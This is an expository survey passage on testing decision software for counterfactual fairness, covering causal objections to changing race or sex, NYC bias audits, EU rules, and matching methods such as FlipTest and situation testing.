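### How little a pass shows

Fawkes and Evans use a simple example to show why equal approval rates are weak evidence of counterfactual fairness. With two values of A and two possible decisions, there are four kinds of people: those the program would approve either way, those it would refuse either way, those it would approve only with A = 0, and those it would approve only with A = 1. If A is unconfounded, the approval rates and one unknown number, λ, determine the sizes of all four groups, where λ is the share of people the program would refuse either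 way.

Program Q refuses 72.6% of each group, so λ can be anything from about 45% to 72.6%. The share of applicants for whom the decision depends on A is 2 × (72.6% − λ), so Q is counterfactually fair only if λ is 72.6%. For a program that approved half of each group, the share could be anything from zero to 100%, so equal rates would be compatible with every decision depending on A.

They also prove that if one chose the probabilities at random in a model where all variables are discrete, there would be zero chance of getting a model in which any program that uses features affected by A was exactly counterfactually fair. Such programs may still exist in practice, because real probabilities are not chosen at random and there may be a reason why two effects cancel. But a tester should have such a reason in mind before concluding that a program like Q is counterfactually fair.

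With further assumptions, a pass can sometimes confirm counterfactual fairness. Plečko and Bareinboim mention monotonicity, which here could mean that having A = 1 never causes anyone to be refused a loan. If that were true and the two approval rates were equal, having A = 1 could not cause anyone to be approved either, because any such approvals would make the rates differ. The program would then be counterfactually fair. This assumption would be hard to defend for Program Q without already knowing ρ, since Q takes ten points off everyone with A = 1.

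Tests of path-specific fairness have a similar limitation. Bhadane and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, testing the Berkeley admissions for a path-specific version of counterfactual fairness amounts to testing the inequalities described earlier, and satisfying those inequalities did not show that the admissions were fair.

### Refuting a causal model

Approval rates and predictions can also be evidence against the causal model behind a supposedly fair program. Rosenblatt and Witter tested their own versions of the law school predictors this way. They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether values tend to rank higher in some groups than in others.

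The predictor based on inferred knowledge passed the test, which found no sign of a difference between the groups (p = 0.95). The predictor based on residuals failed. Under its model, whatever remains of the entrance exam score after subtracting the effects of race and sex is independent of both. If that were true, differences as large as those observed would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁷ samples. Subtracting a group's average evidently did not remove the association with race and sex.

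Rosenblatt and Witter say this predictor only ostensibly satisfies counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that a failure like this counts against the causal model, not the definition. Both points seem fair. The residuals contradict the assumptions behind the claim that the predictor is fair, so that claim needs a different model. The knowledge-based predictor avoids that problem, but its p-value is not evidence that the inferred variable is really knowledge, or that a student would have had the same amount of it if their race or sex had been different.

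*Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (Rehill, 2023) uses machine learning to estimate the part of each feature that the protected attributes predict, subtracts it, and bases predictions on the remainder. Nobody can directly measure whether the resulting predictions are counterfactually fair, so Rehill suggests checking that their averages are about equal across groups, as a safeguard against a badly wrong model.

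This check assumes that the groups do not differ in the underlying qualities the predictions are supposed to capture. Rehill defends that assumption partly by pointing out that researchers who claimed to find innate differences between races or sexes have often relied on poor measurements and mistaken social differences for innate ones. That may be a good reason for a designer to adopt the assumption, but a tester who uses it to reject someone else's program still has to consider whether the gap could have come from confounding or from how people came to be included in the data.

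## What it means to change a person's race or sex

Computing a counterfactual means replacing A = 0 with A = 1 and running the equations again. When A stands for race or sex, some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers doubt that the new value describes a possible version of the same person.

### The no-manipulation objection

The older doubt comes from statistics. In the approach Donald Rubin and Paul Holland developed, the effect of a treatment on a person is the difference between what would happen to that person with it and without it. A cause therefore has to be something the same person could either undergo or not. Holland's slogan for this was "no causation without manipulation".

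Race fails this requirement in two ways, as Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Nobody can change an applicant's race at the moment of a decision. And almost everything else about the applicant came after the supposed treatment, so an analyst who holds it fixed may also hold fixed some of the effect. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a free newspaper and a $50,000 bank loan without collateral. The makeup changed Murphy's appearance, but if he had been white since birth, he would also have had a different upbringing, and perhaps a different education, sense of humour and way of speaking.

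The first of these problems is not very serious. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everyone understands what that experiment would involve.

The second problem affects some definitions more than others. Counterfactual fairness holds only the background variables fixed, so for the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, "the same person" means someone with U = 5. But if race affects nearly everything about people's lives, U may include so little about a person that it is hard to say whose life the counterfactual describes.

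Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even though nobody could carry out all of them together. Two such interventions would be changing the name on an application and changing the neighbourhood where a child grows up. In their view, we can call the unfairness real because plausible causal chains lead from race to the outcome, whether or not anyone could manipulate them.

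This is a reasonable reply, but a tester still has to know which interventions the shorthand covers. Weinberger suggests that the problem with "non-manipulable" variables is often too many possible interventions rather than none. One philosopher has imagined altering a fetus's genes to change the future child's race. Even if that made sense, it would not help with the case of a job candidate turned down last week, because a person with such a different life might never have applied.

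The choice of intervention also explains why the attribute swap and counterfactual fairness give contradictory results for Program Q. The swap changes A only on the application form, while counterfactual fairness changes A early enough to affect the credit score.

### The objection from social constitution

Kohler-Hausmann's main objection would remain even if changing someone's race were easy. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the objection for causal graphs. It begins with modularity, the assumption that one can change any mechanism in a causal model without changing the others. Calculating direct and indirect effects depends on this assumption because it requires changing A along one path and not another.

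The next premise is that race and sex consist partly of the things that a model lists as their effects. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example, attending Mass on Sunday and believing that the Pope is infallible help make Catholicism the religion it is, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule and are not caused by it. A model with arrows from "Catholic" to these practices and beliefs represents them as effects of a separate property of being Catholic. In that model, every Catholic could start attending synagogue on Saturdays, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and all its other effects.

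They argue that sex works the same way in the Berkeley graph, which has arrows from sex to department and from sex to admission. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people think of mathematics as a subject for men, partly because more men apply to study it. If women applied as often as men, this association would weaken, and a committee might react differently to the word "female" on a form. Changing how sex affects the choice of department would therefore change how sex affects admission, and modularity would fail.

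Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't the kind of discrimination that concerns the law, because earlobes have no wider social significance. Sex has that significance because of patterns in work, education and status, which causal models treat as effects of sex. An analyst who removes these patterns to isolate "sex alone" is left with a trait much like attached earlobes, and can no longer explain why acting on it is especially wrong.

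The conclusion is that "the same person with another race or sex" either describes nobody or leaves out the facts that make the treatment discriminatory. This objection seems strongest against thought experiments that change a whole population. If everyone had A = 1, race as we know it would not exist, and neither would the equation for credit scores, whereas changing one applicant would leave society as it is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can imagine an individual Catholic who never goes to Mass, but they deny that comparing such people isolates the effect of being Catholic, because Mass is still part of what others understand "Catholic" to mean.

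### Does the objection assume too much?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) similarly conclude, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, that counterfactual fairness may depend on a mistaken theory of race. Sceptics think that races do not exist, which would leave nothing to change. Social constructivists think that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that nobody could then vary a person's race as a separate attribute. That leaves the view that race is a biological trait, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

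Part of their criticism is mistaken, because they describe counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race and leaving everything else the same, which is closer to the attribute swap. But they also ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race, which is a question for every causal graph in this field. They list ten kinds of assumption that designers should state before using counterfactuals, including what the designers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

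The elimination also seems too quick, because a social construct can be separate from the signs by which people recognise it. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Originals cost far more than near-perfect forgeries only because of how people value art. An experimenter could not turn a forgery into an original, but could describe a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Lower offers would show that authenticity affects the price, even though authenticity is more than a label. In a society that treats people according to race, researchers could similarly test the effect of race by changing its signs.

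*Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because race often violates the conditions for inferring causation.

### Changing a component or a perception

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) try to avoid the problem by dividing race into components, such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Some of these can change even if race as a whole cannot. A researcher can expose people to a racial cue and measure their reactions, or study how one component varies within a single racial group.

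A test's results will depend on which component of race it changes. *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a later lecture on the same work (Wasow and Sen, 2025), lists surnames that could serve as cues, such as Washington (about 90% of people with the name are Black) and Jefferson (75%). It also cites a finding that skin tone explains more economic variation than racial categories do in Haiti, but less in Guatemala. A test that changed only skin tone could therefore capture most of the effect of race in Haiti but miss much of it in Guatemala.

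Kohler-Hausmann objects that the bundle metaphor suggests each stick would stay the same without the others. But a dialect may affect a job interview only because it is connected to the rest of the bundle. Weinberger adds that the metaphor does not explain why researchers swap names in the particular way they do. They choose names from which an employer will infer race, so a name is better understood as a signal of race than as a part of the bundle.

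Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, instead propose changing how a decision-maker perceives the applicant's race. The decision-maker becomes the subject of the experiment, and the treatment happens when they first perceive the applicant's race. The applicant's earlier life can then stay fixed, which deals with both parts of the no-manipulation objection, but the experiment doesn't measure any effect race had on the applicant before that moment. For the lender, this amounts to holding the score at 55.

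The timing of the change determines what an analyst may hold fixed. In a North Carolina case that Kohler-Hausmann discusses, an expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops to see whether deputies treated Latino drivers differently. The judge objected that the analysis did not account for factors such as how drivers behaved towards the police. But deputies observe this behaviour only after seeing the driver, so their perception of the driver's ethnicity may already have affected what they recorded.

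It is also unclear what people perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which typically Black names led people to form beliefs about applicants' social class and criminal records. A researcher could prevent this by stating every applicant's income and criminal record. Doing so removes a confounder if those beliefs are separate from the perception of race, but if they are part of that perception, it removes some of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

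Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate this with a society that believes in witches. Observers watch a woman move her lips and wave a small stick. If she has a pointed hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell, and otherwise they see a woman talking to herself. The hat and warts change what they think she is doing, so these observers could not compare "the same action by a witch and by an ordinary woman."

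They do not conclude that researchers should stop testing for discrimination. They want researchers to say openly what they count as part of race and what they consider fair treatment. Kohler-Hausmann likewise accepts experiments with matched applicants as evidence of discrimination, but for the moral reason that most people agree applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race.

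### A historically Black college

Historically Black colleges are American colleges founded to educate Black students when many others excluded them. They admit students of every race. Suppose the invented lender adds a rule to Program P that takes five points off the score of anyone who attended one of these colleges. Let A = 0 stand for Black applicants and A = 1 for white ones, and suppose everyone accepts race's effect on the decision through the credit score, so that score stays fixed when A changes. A Black applicant with a score of 62 attended a historically Black college. The program lowers the score to 57, below the threshold of 60, and refuses the application.

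To test this decision, one has to settle what the college is in relation to the applicant's race.

If attending the college is an effect of race, the tester must work out where this applicant would have studied if white. If the causal model implies a different kind of college, the deduction disappears, the program approves at 62, and the decision is unfair. The lender might reply that a college affects what people learn and earn, so this route should be permitted too. If the tester agrees, they keep the college the same, and the decision doesn't change.

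If the college is a **part** of race, in the sense that these institutions help make up what it means to be Black in America, the tester should change both together. The program again approves, and the tester needs no equation for choosing a college. To defend the rule, the lender would have to argue that it is fair to penalise people for this part of being Black, and could not call the college a mere consequence of race.

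If the applicant's college is separate from race, perhaps because people choose colleges near home, the tester changes the race and keeps the college the same. The program refuses the applicant in both cases, so race made no difference.

| The college is | What the tester changes | Score after the rule | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect of race, by a forbidden route | Race, and the college if it would have been different | 62 | Unfair |
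| An effect of race, by a permitted route | Race | 57 | Fair |
| A part of race | Race and college together | 62 | Unfair, unless the lender can justify the penalty |
| A separate fact | Race | 57 | Fair |

The first and third answers lead to the same record here, but they differ for a white graduate of the same college with the same score. If the college is an effect of race, this applicant would probably also have gone there if Black, so the refusal does not depend on race. If the college is part of race, the lender has penalised a white applicant for something associated with being Black, and the rule is as objectionable as before.

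The separate-fact answer is the hardest to defend, since these colleges exist because of racial exclusion. Even if applicants simply followed their parents to a college, the college would still be suspect under Kusner and colleagues' suggestion of protecting the causes of A, because those causes include the parents' race. Choosing between "effect" and "part" is more difficult, because both answers can imply the same pattern of attendance, and then no data could show which is right. An attribute swap changes the race field and leaves the college in place, which avoids the question but gives the same result as the separate-fact answer, without any argument for it.

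A tester who changes the college must choose a replacement. Kohler-Hausmann describes the same difficulty with school diplomas. If a Black and a white applicant both list a diploma, an employer may assume the Black applicant's school was worse. Giving both a diploma from a mostly white school may prompt other assumptions, and integrated schools may be rare in the applicants' city. No choice of school is racially neutral, though a researcher can defend a particular choice.

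Similar disputes arise over sex. Weinberger discusses an employer who fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept the job, which suggests discrimination by sex. A woman married to a woman would also have lost it, which suggests discrimination by sexual orientation instead. Both comparisons change the employee's sex, but only the second also changes the spouse's.

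### Changing what a program reads

A tester can run the revised program with and without the college on the record, and the five-point deduction will show up however the college is related to race. None of the objections above apply to this kind of test, because a program's input is well defined even when race is not.

Weinberger explains when such a change reveals something about race. Let C be the category, S a signal of it and Y the decision. Outside the test, S usually has the value s for people in category c and s′ for people in category c′. The tester changes S from s to s′ and sees whether Y changes. The person's category stays the same, but the program receives the signal usually associated with the other category.

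The signal of race or sex has to be reliable. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers similar résumés under typically Black or typically white names and compared how many led to a call. They first surveyed people about the names and dropped some, including Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not identify that way. This matters for later tests that change names in prompts to language models, because software may respond to different signals than people notice.

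Such a test establishes less than counterfactual fairness requires. It shows whether the program would have treated this record differently with another signal, but not whether the applicant would have had a different record. It can also miss part of the program's own response to race. Weinberger notes that measuring the whole influence of race by a given route requires changing enough signals to account for all of it. A program that reads a name, a postcode and a college may still detect an applicant's race after the tester has changed the name. For the revised Program P, a tester who counted the college as a qualification would change only the name and the race field and find no difference, while a tester who counted it as a signal would also change it and find the five-point difference.

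## Obstacles to causal tests on deployed systems

Anyone who has the program can easily remove a college from an applicant's record and run the program again, but most people interested in testing deployed software do not have it. What a tester can do depends on whether they are the developer, an auditor under contract, or an outsider such as a researcher, a journalist or a rejected applicant.

| | Developer | Contracted auditor | Outsider |
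|---|---|---|---|
| Can run the program on chosen inputs | Yes | If the client allows it | Only by applying, or through a public interface |
| Can see how raw data become features | Yes, except in components from other companies | If the client discloses it | No |
| Can see past decisions | If customers share them | Whatever the client supplies | Published totals at best |
| Knows the race and sex of the people judged | If someone collected them | If the client collected and can share them | Rarely |

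Even developers may lack the data they need for a causal test. A company that sells hiring software has the code but not the applicants' records, which the employers who buy the software hold.

### What practitioners do

*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* reports on interviews held in June and July 2024 with 22 people at a large South American software company. The interviewees included nine data scientists, four designers, four testers and three programmers, and they worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy sector, language models for education, and facial recognition. The researchers used GPT-4 Omni to pick out passages about fairness testing, checked a fifth of these against the transcripts, and grouped the passages into themes by hand.

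The practitioners mainly checked whether a system worked for diverse people, whether it behaved consistently on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the training data were balanced. They altered images, generated synthetic examples, ran A/B tests, and calculated accuracy, precision and recall, which reveal unfairness only if they are calculated separately for each group. Most of the methods were ad hoc, and data scientists and programmers did most of the work, with little help from testers. The practitioners complained of unrepresentative data, too little time, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, gaps in their teams' expertise, and models whose behaviour they could not explain.

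None of the methods in the study starts from a causal model of the people the software evaluates. So these developers were not running causal tests, even though they had better access than anyone else. The study covered only four projects at one company, none of them in lending or hiring, so other developers may do more.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires audits of hiring software and makes employers publish a summary of the results. Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an independent auditor must at least test a tool for disparate impact. The details are in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), which defines an impact ratio:

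impact ratio = selection rate of a category ÷ selection rate of the most selected category

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the overall median.

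The auditor only counts outcomes and does not estimate what would have happened to someone with a different race or sex, so the audit is not a causal test. The requirements are a minimum, so an auditor could add one. If the rule covered the invented lender, Program P would have an impact ratio of about 0.05 for applicants with A = 0, and Program Q would have a ratio of 1. The audit would therefore raise concerns about P but not Q, the reverse of the attribute swap's result.

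In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every audit they could find from July 2023, when enforcement began, to early November 2024. These 116 audits, in 44 reports, show how much an outsider can learn from audits of real systems.

### The program has no field for the protected attribute

A program that reads images, such as the company's facial recognition system, has no field for skin tone that a tester could change. One practitioner described bringing in people with different skin tones and watching how the algorithm responded. But two people differ in many ways besides skin tone, so this test at best compares similar people. Altering skin tone in an image of one person would be closer to swapping that attribute alone. The study also quotes a practitioner who changed shirts, positions and features of people's hands.

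If a program has no input field for the attribute, the tester cannot swap it, or the program passes the swap test automatically, as Program P did. The tester can still run the other causal tests, as happened with Program P, if another source gives each person's attribute.

A developer or auditor may be able to link decisions to a separate file of applicants' race and sex. An outsider usually has to send in applications that differ in signals of race or sex, such as names, and can learn only how the system responds to those signals.

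### The tester cannot choose the inputs or see the features

Software often converts an application into features before making a decision, and a test's result can depend on whether the tester changes an attribute before or after that conversion. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a bank hides each applicant's sex in the last digit of the salary. Changing the sex field after this step would not affect the decision, but changing it on the original application would change both the digit and the decision.

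Many testers cannot make either change. Under New York's rule, auditors use data from a tool's past decisions, so they can complete an audit without running it. Past decisions can sometimes replace new runs. Program Q reads only two fields, so to learn its decision for A = 1 and a score of 65, an auditor can look for a past applicant with that record. But even a program that reads only 20 yes-or-no fields can receive more than a million different records, and most of the records an auditor needs will not be in the files.

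This obstacle blocks both the attribute swap and the test for counterfactual fairness. A pathway estimate needs no new runs, because it compares people already in the records, but the analyst needs data on the confounders and mediators. Auditors in an earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite had trouble getting even the data that New York's simpler audits require.

Outsiders often cannot find out whether an audit exists. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The missing audits do not prove that the companies broke New York City's AI hiring law, because employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under it (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). In a December 2025 audit, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of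 the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

### Data about the applicants are missing

Race or sex was unknown for some applicants in 83% of the New York audits. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants did not state their group. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate must satisfy

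s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60%. With the men's rate still at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

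By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, because it assigns everyone with missing data to a single group. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors cannot fill these gaps in a bias audit by using software to infer applicants' race or sex. This avoids errors such as those from guessing race from surnames, but it leaves auditors dependent on what applicants chose to report.

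When demographic data are missing, a tester cannot estimate how the protected attribute A affects the other features. The tester may also be unable to estimate pathway effects or compare approval rates, a comparison that can sometimes refute counterfactual fairness. The tester can still run the attribute swap, which needs only the program and a set of records.

Gerchick and colleagues also could not identify the job in 62% of audits, so an outsider could rarely compare applicants for the same job, as Bickel and colleagues compared applicants to the same Berkeley department. The rule also lets auditors combine data from several employers and different kinds of jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same analyses. An applicant whom JetBlue rejected could not tell how much of the data came from JetBlue.

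### The program is only part of the decision

Employers who use the same scoring tool can set different cutoffs, but New York's audits compare scores with the median. Suppose a vendor sells the invented credit score X to several lenders, and the two groups of applicants are the same size. The overall median is 55, and 16% of applicants with A = 0 score above it, compared with 84% of those with A = 1, so the published impact ratio would be 0.19. That figure would not match the ratio for a lender with a cutoff of 45, which would be 0.84, or for one with a cutoff of 60, which would be about 0.05.

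Other parts of the software can also be unfair. If an online form rejected names with accents, for example, some applicants would never reach the program that makes the decision, and no test of that program would reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues knew of no work that tested the fairness of components outside machine learning, such as data storage and user interfaces, or of machine-learning frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build models. Their literature search ended in May 2023, so their observation is now more than three years old. By 2024, designers in the practitioner study were testing user interfaces for bias, though the study does not describe how.

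Many decisions also involve a person. An attribute swap does not work well on a loan officer, who may remember an application when it is resubmitted with the applicant's sex changed. Résumé experiments avoid this by sending different versions to different employers, but they measure an average effect, not how one employer would have treated the same applicant if the attribute had been different.

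So a swap on the program can show how the program behaves, but not how the whole process treats an applicant. Testing the whole process for counterfactual fairness would also require a model of how the officer responds to the program's output. A pathway estimate is more practical because an analyst can apply it to the final decisions without separating the officer's effect from the software's.

An outsider who submits applications tests the whole process but usually cannot tell which part caused a difference. A developer can test each part of its own software but may never see what customers do with the output. A contracted auditor could study both the software and its use, though New York's rule does not require this. The rule applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so a tool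 that counts exactly as much as an interview is exempt.

### The program or the population changes

Both runs of an attribute swap must use the same version of the program. Suppose a tester submits a record with A = 0 and a score of 55 to Program P, which refuses it. The lender then lowers the threshold from 60 to 50, and P approves the copy with A = 1. The tester would wrongly conclude that A had changed the decision. A developer can keep a fixed version for testing, and an auditor can ask for one, but an outsider may not know about the update.

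Some programs, particularly language models, also give different outputs for the same input. One practitioner described a model that sometimes produced meaningless answers and at other times seemed very reliable. Testers have to run each input to such a program many times and compare how often each output occurs.

The New York audits show how hard it is to follow a system over time. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not easily tell whether a change in the results came from a change in the tool. Some of the later audits used newer applicants' data, while others seemed to cover the same period as before. Some employers or auditors also overwrote the earlier audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

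Pathway estimates and findings of counterfactual fairness can go out of date even if the program stays the same. If the effect of A on credit scores fell from ten points to four, Program Q would stop being counterfactually fair, although the result of a swap on a particular record would not change. Several practitioners admitted that they had not thoroughly tested how their systems would respond to large changes in the data.

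### The test inputs may describe nobody

Swapping an attribute can create impossible records, such as the female "husband" in the census data. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* notes that such records can produce false positives, here meaning failures that may never affect a real applicant. The swap can still be run, but its results are harder to interpret. A test of counterfactual fairness should use realistic records if its causal model is right, and several tools try to build them. Pathway estimates avoid the problem by comparing real people, but they need enough people with each relevant combination of features.

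Developers and auditors with real records can check whether anyone resembles the swapped applicant. Outsiders have to rely on their own judgement.

Test data can be unrealistic even when nobody swaps anything. New York allows artificial test data when there are too few past decisions for a statistically significant audit, but the city has set no standards for that data. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. If such scores are independent of race and sex, the impact ratios will tend towards 1 in a large sample, however the real tool behaves.

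### Nobody has set how large a difference counts as a fault

American regulators often use the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law calls it "merely a rule of thumb". About 53% of the New York audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, though never in a comparison by sex alone. The city sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on the results, but they must still obey other discrimination laws.

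There is less guidance on what counts as passing a causal test. Taken literally, the definitions of counterfactual fairness and of Galhotra and colleagues' "causal fairness" allow no failures, a standard few useful programs could meet. If a tester is willing to accept some failures, someone has to decide how many. Kim and Kim's method, for example, does not determine whether the remaining distance of 0.12 between their predictions for male and female students is small enough. It is equally unclear whether an average direct effect of one percentage point is small enough. These tests can be run without a threshold, but the tester then has no oracle for deciding whether the program has passed.

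Without a threshold, whoever runs the test has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a pass. Practitioners told researchers that they did not always have clear metrics. Developers can at least choose a limit before they see the results, and outsiders can publish the size of a difference and let others judge it. Contracted auditors, however, have a client who would presumably prefer a pass. One auditor in New York declared that tools "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed.

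### The European Union's rules

Like New York's law, the European Union's AI Act does not require a causal test of bias. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or other harms, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The article does not specify a fairness metric or a threshold.

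These duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management. The others are still in development and could still specify how to test for bias.

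The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses the shortage of demographic data. It lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as race and health, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. Providers of other systems, and organisations that use AI systems, may also do so if strictly necessary. This could give developers the data they need for a pathway estimate by race. The conditions on using sensitive data do not apply to sex and age, because they are not among the sensitive categories.

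But the regulation forbids access by "other parties", so an independent researcher could not get the data this way. Neither could contracted auditors, if they count as other parties. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A developer who updates the program later might therefore have to collect the data again before repeating the test.

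## Constructing a counterfactual counterpart for each test case

A tester without structural equations needs another way to decide how the rest of a record should change when A changes. The verdict on the program then depends on the method used.

### Matching people across groups

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, match each member of one group with a member of the other and compare the program's decisions about the two. They choose the matches by optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. If each group has n people, the method looks for the one-to-one matching f that minimises

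(1/n) Σ c(x, f(x))

where c(x, f(x)) is the cost of changing the features of person x into those of the match. Black and colleagues add up the differences in all the features and square the total. Other cost functions are possible, and choosing one means deciding which people count as similar.

Here is the cheapest matching for six invented applicants from each group, with the lender's decisions about each pair.

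| Score with A = 0 | Matched score with A = 1 | Program P | Program Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 54 | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| 47 | 56 | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| 49 | 59 | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| 52 | 61 | Approves only A = 1 | Refuses both |
| 55 | 65 | Approves only A = 1 | Approves both |
| 59 | 68 | Approves only A = 1 | Approves both |

The matching pairs the lowest score in one group with the lowest in the other, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Swapping partners between two pairs would increase the sum of squared differences. For example, matching 52 with 61 and 55 with 65 gives 9² + 10² = 181, whereas matching 52 with 65 and 55 with 61 gives 13² + 6² = 205. Without the squares, both arrangements would total 19, and neither would be preferable.

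Black and colleagues use the term "flipset" for the people whose decisions differ from their matches'. They divide it into a negative flipset, for people who were refused although their matches were approved, and a positive flipset for the reverse. Under Program P, three of the six applicants with A = 0 are in the negative flipset and none are in the positive one. Under Program Q, both flipsets are empty. Among all the lender's applicants, each match would score ten points higher, so P's negative flipset would contain 48% of applicants with A = 0 and Q's flipsets would still be empty.

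These verdicts match those of counterfactual fairness only because matching by rank amounts to assuming ρ = 1 in the model with two background variables. The records, and therefore the matches, would be the same with a lower ρ, or if birthplace caused the ten-point gap, so FlipTest can pass Q or fail P when counterfactual fairness would not. Black and colleagues accept this. They are looking for patterns that may indicate discrimination, and they point out that disparate impact law does not require the protected attribute to have caused the difference.

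The difference in size between the two flipsets reflects only the difference in approval rates. An exact matching uses everyone once, so the size of the positive flipset minus the size of the negative one equals the number approved in the first group minus the number approved in the second. The flipsets are more informative when they are large but equal in size. The lender who approves the top 27% of applicants with A = 0 and the bottom 27% of those with A = 1 satisfies demographic parity, but each flipset would contain 27% of the applicants with A = 0.

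In a less obvious case of this kind, Black and colleagues used artificial job applicants with two features, work experience and hair length, and a program trained to hire men and women at similar rates. The program had learned to give hair length slightly more weight than experience. In a test set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, it hired 27% of the men and 30% of the women.

After matching, 715 women had been rejected although their male matches were hired, and 1,215 had been hired although their matches were rejected. The 715 tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. Black and colleagues also produce a transparency report, which shows how the people in a flipset differ from their matches on each feature. The rejected women had much less experience than their matches, while the hired women had much longer hair than their matches. Hair length, unlike experience,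 is usually not a good reason to hire someone, so an auditor would have a specific problem to investigate that the hiring rates alone would not have revealed.

The exact counts are less reliable. Exact matching is slow for large groups and is not defined for new people, so Black and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to approximate it. An exact matching would have made the flipsets differ in size by about 300, the number of extra women hired, but they differ by 500. When Black and colleagues tested the approximation on two groups with identical distributions, where there should have been almost no flips, each flipset still contained about 3% of the data.

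Black and colleagues also compared their matches with counterfactuals from Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model of the law school data. They tested a program that predicted whether students would finish in the top half of the class. Its prediction changed for 811 Black students with the causal counterfactuals and for 835 with the matches. Black and colleagues call the results nearly identical, but similar totals do not show that the same students were affected, and those whose predictions changed with the matches tended to have higher grades and test scores. Even perfect agreement would only have shown that the matching reproduces the knowledge model, and nobody can confirm that the model is correct.

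### The two legal comparators

Discrimination law also relies on matching. A person who complains of discrimination usually has to point to a comparator, someone in a similar situation who does not belong to the protected group and got better treatment. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. A *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. A *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments") comparator also has features adjusted for the attribute's effects. For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, the *ceteris paribus* comparator scores 55 and the *mutatis mutandis* comparator scores 65.

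Situation testing is a three-step procedure that uses the *ceteris paribus* comparator. It is named after a legal method of gathering evidence, which Thanh and colleagues adapted in 2011 to search records of decisions.

1. Find the k people in the complainant's own group whose features are closest to the complainant's. They are the control group.
2. Find the k people outside that group whose features are closest to the complainant's. They are the test group.
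3. Subtract the test group's refusal rate from the control group's. A positive difference suggests discrimination.

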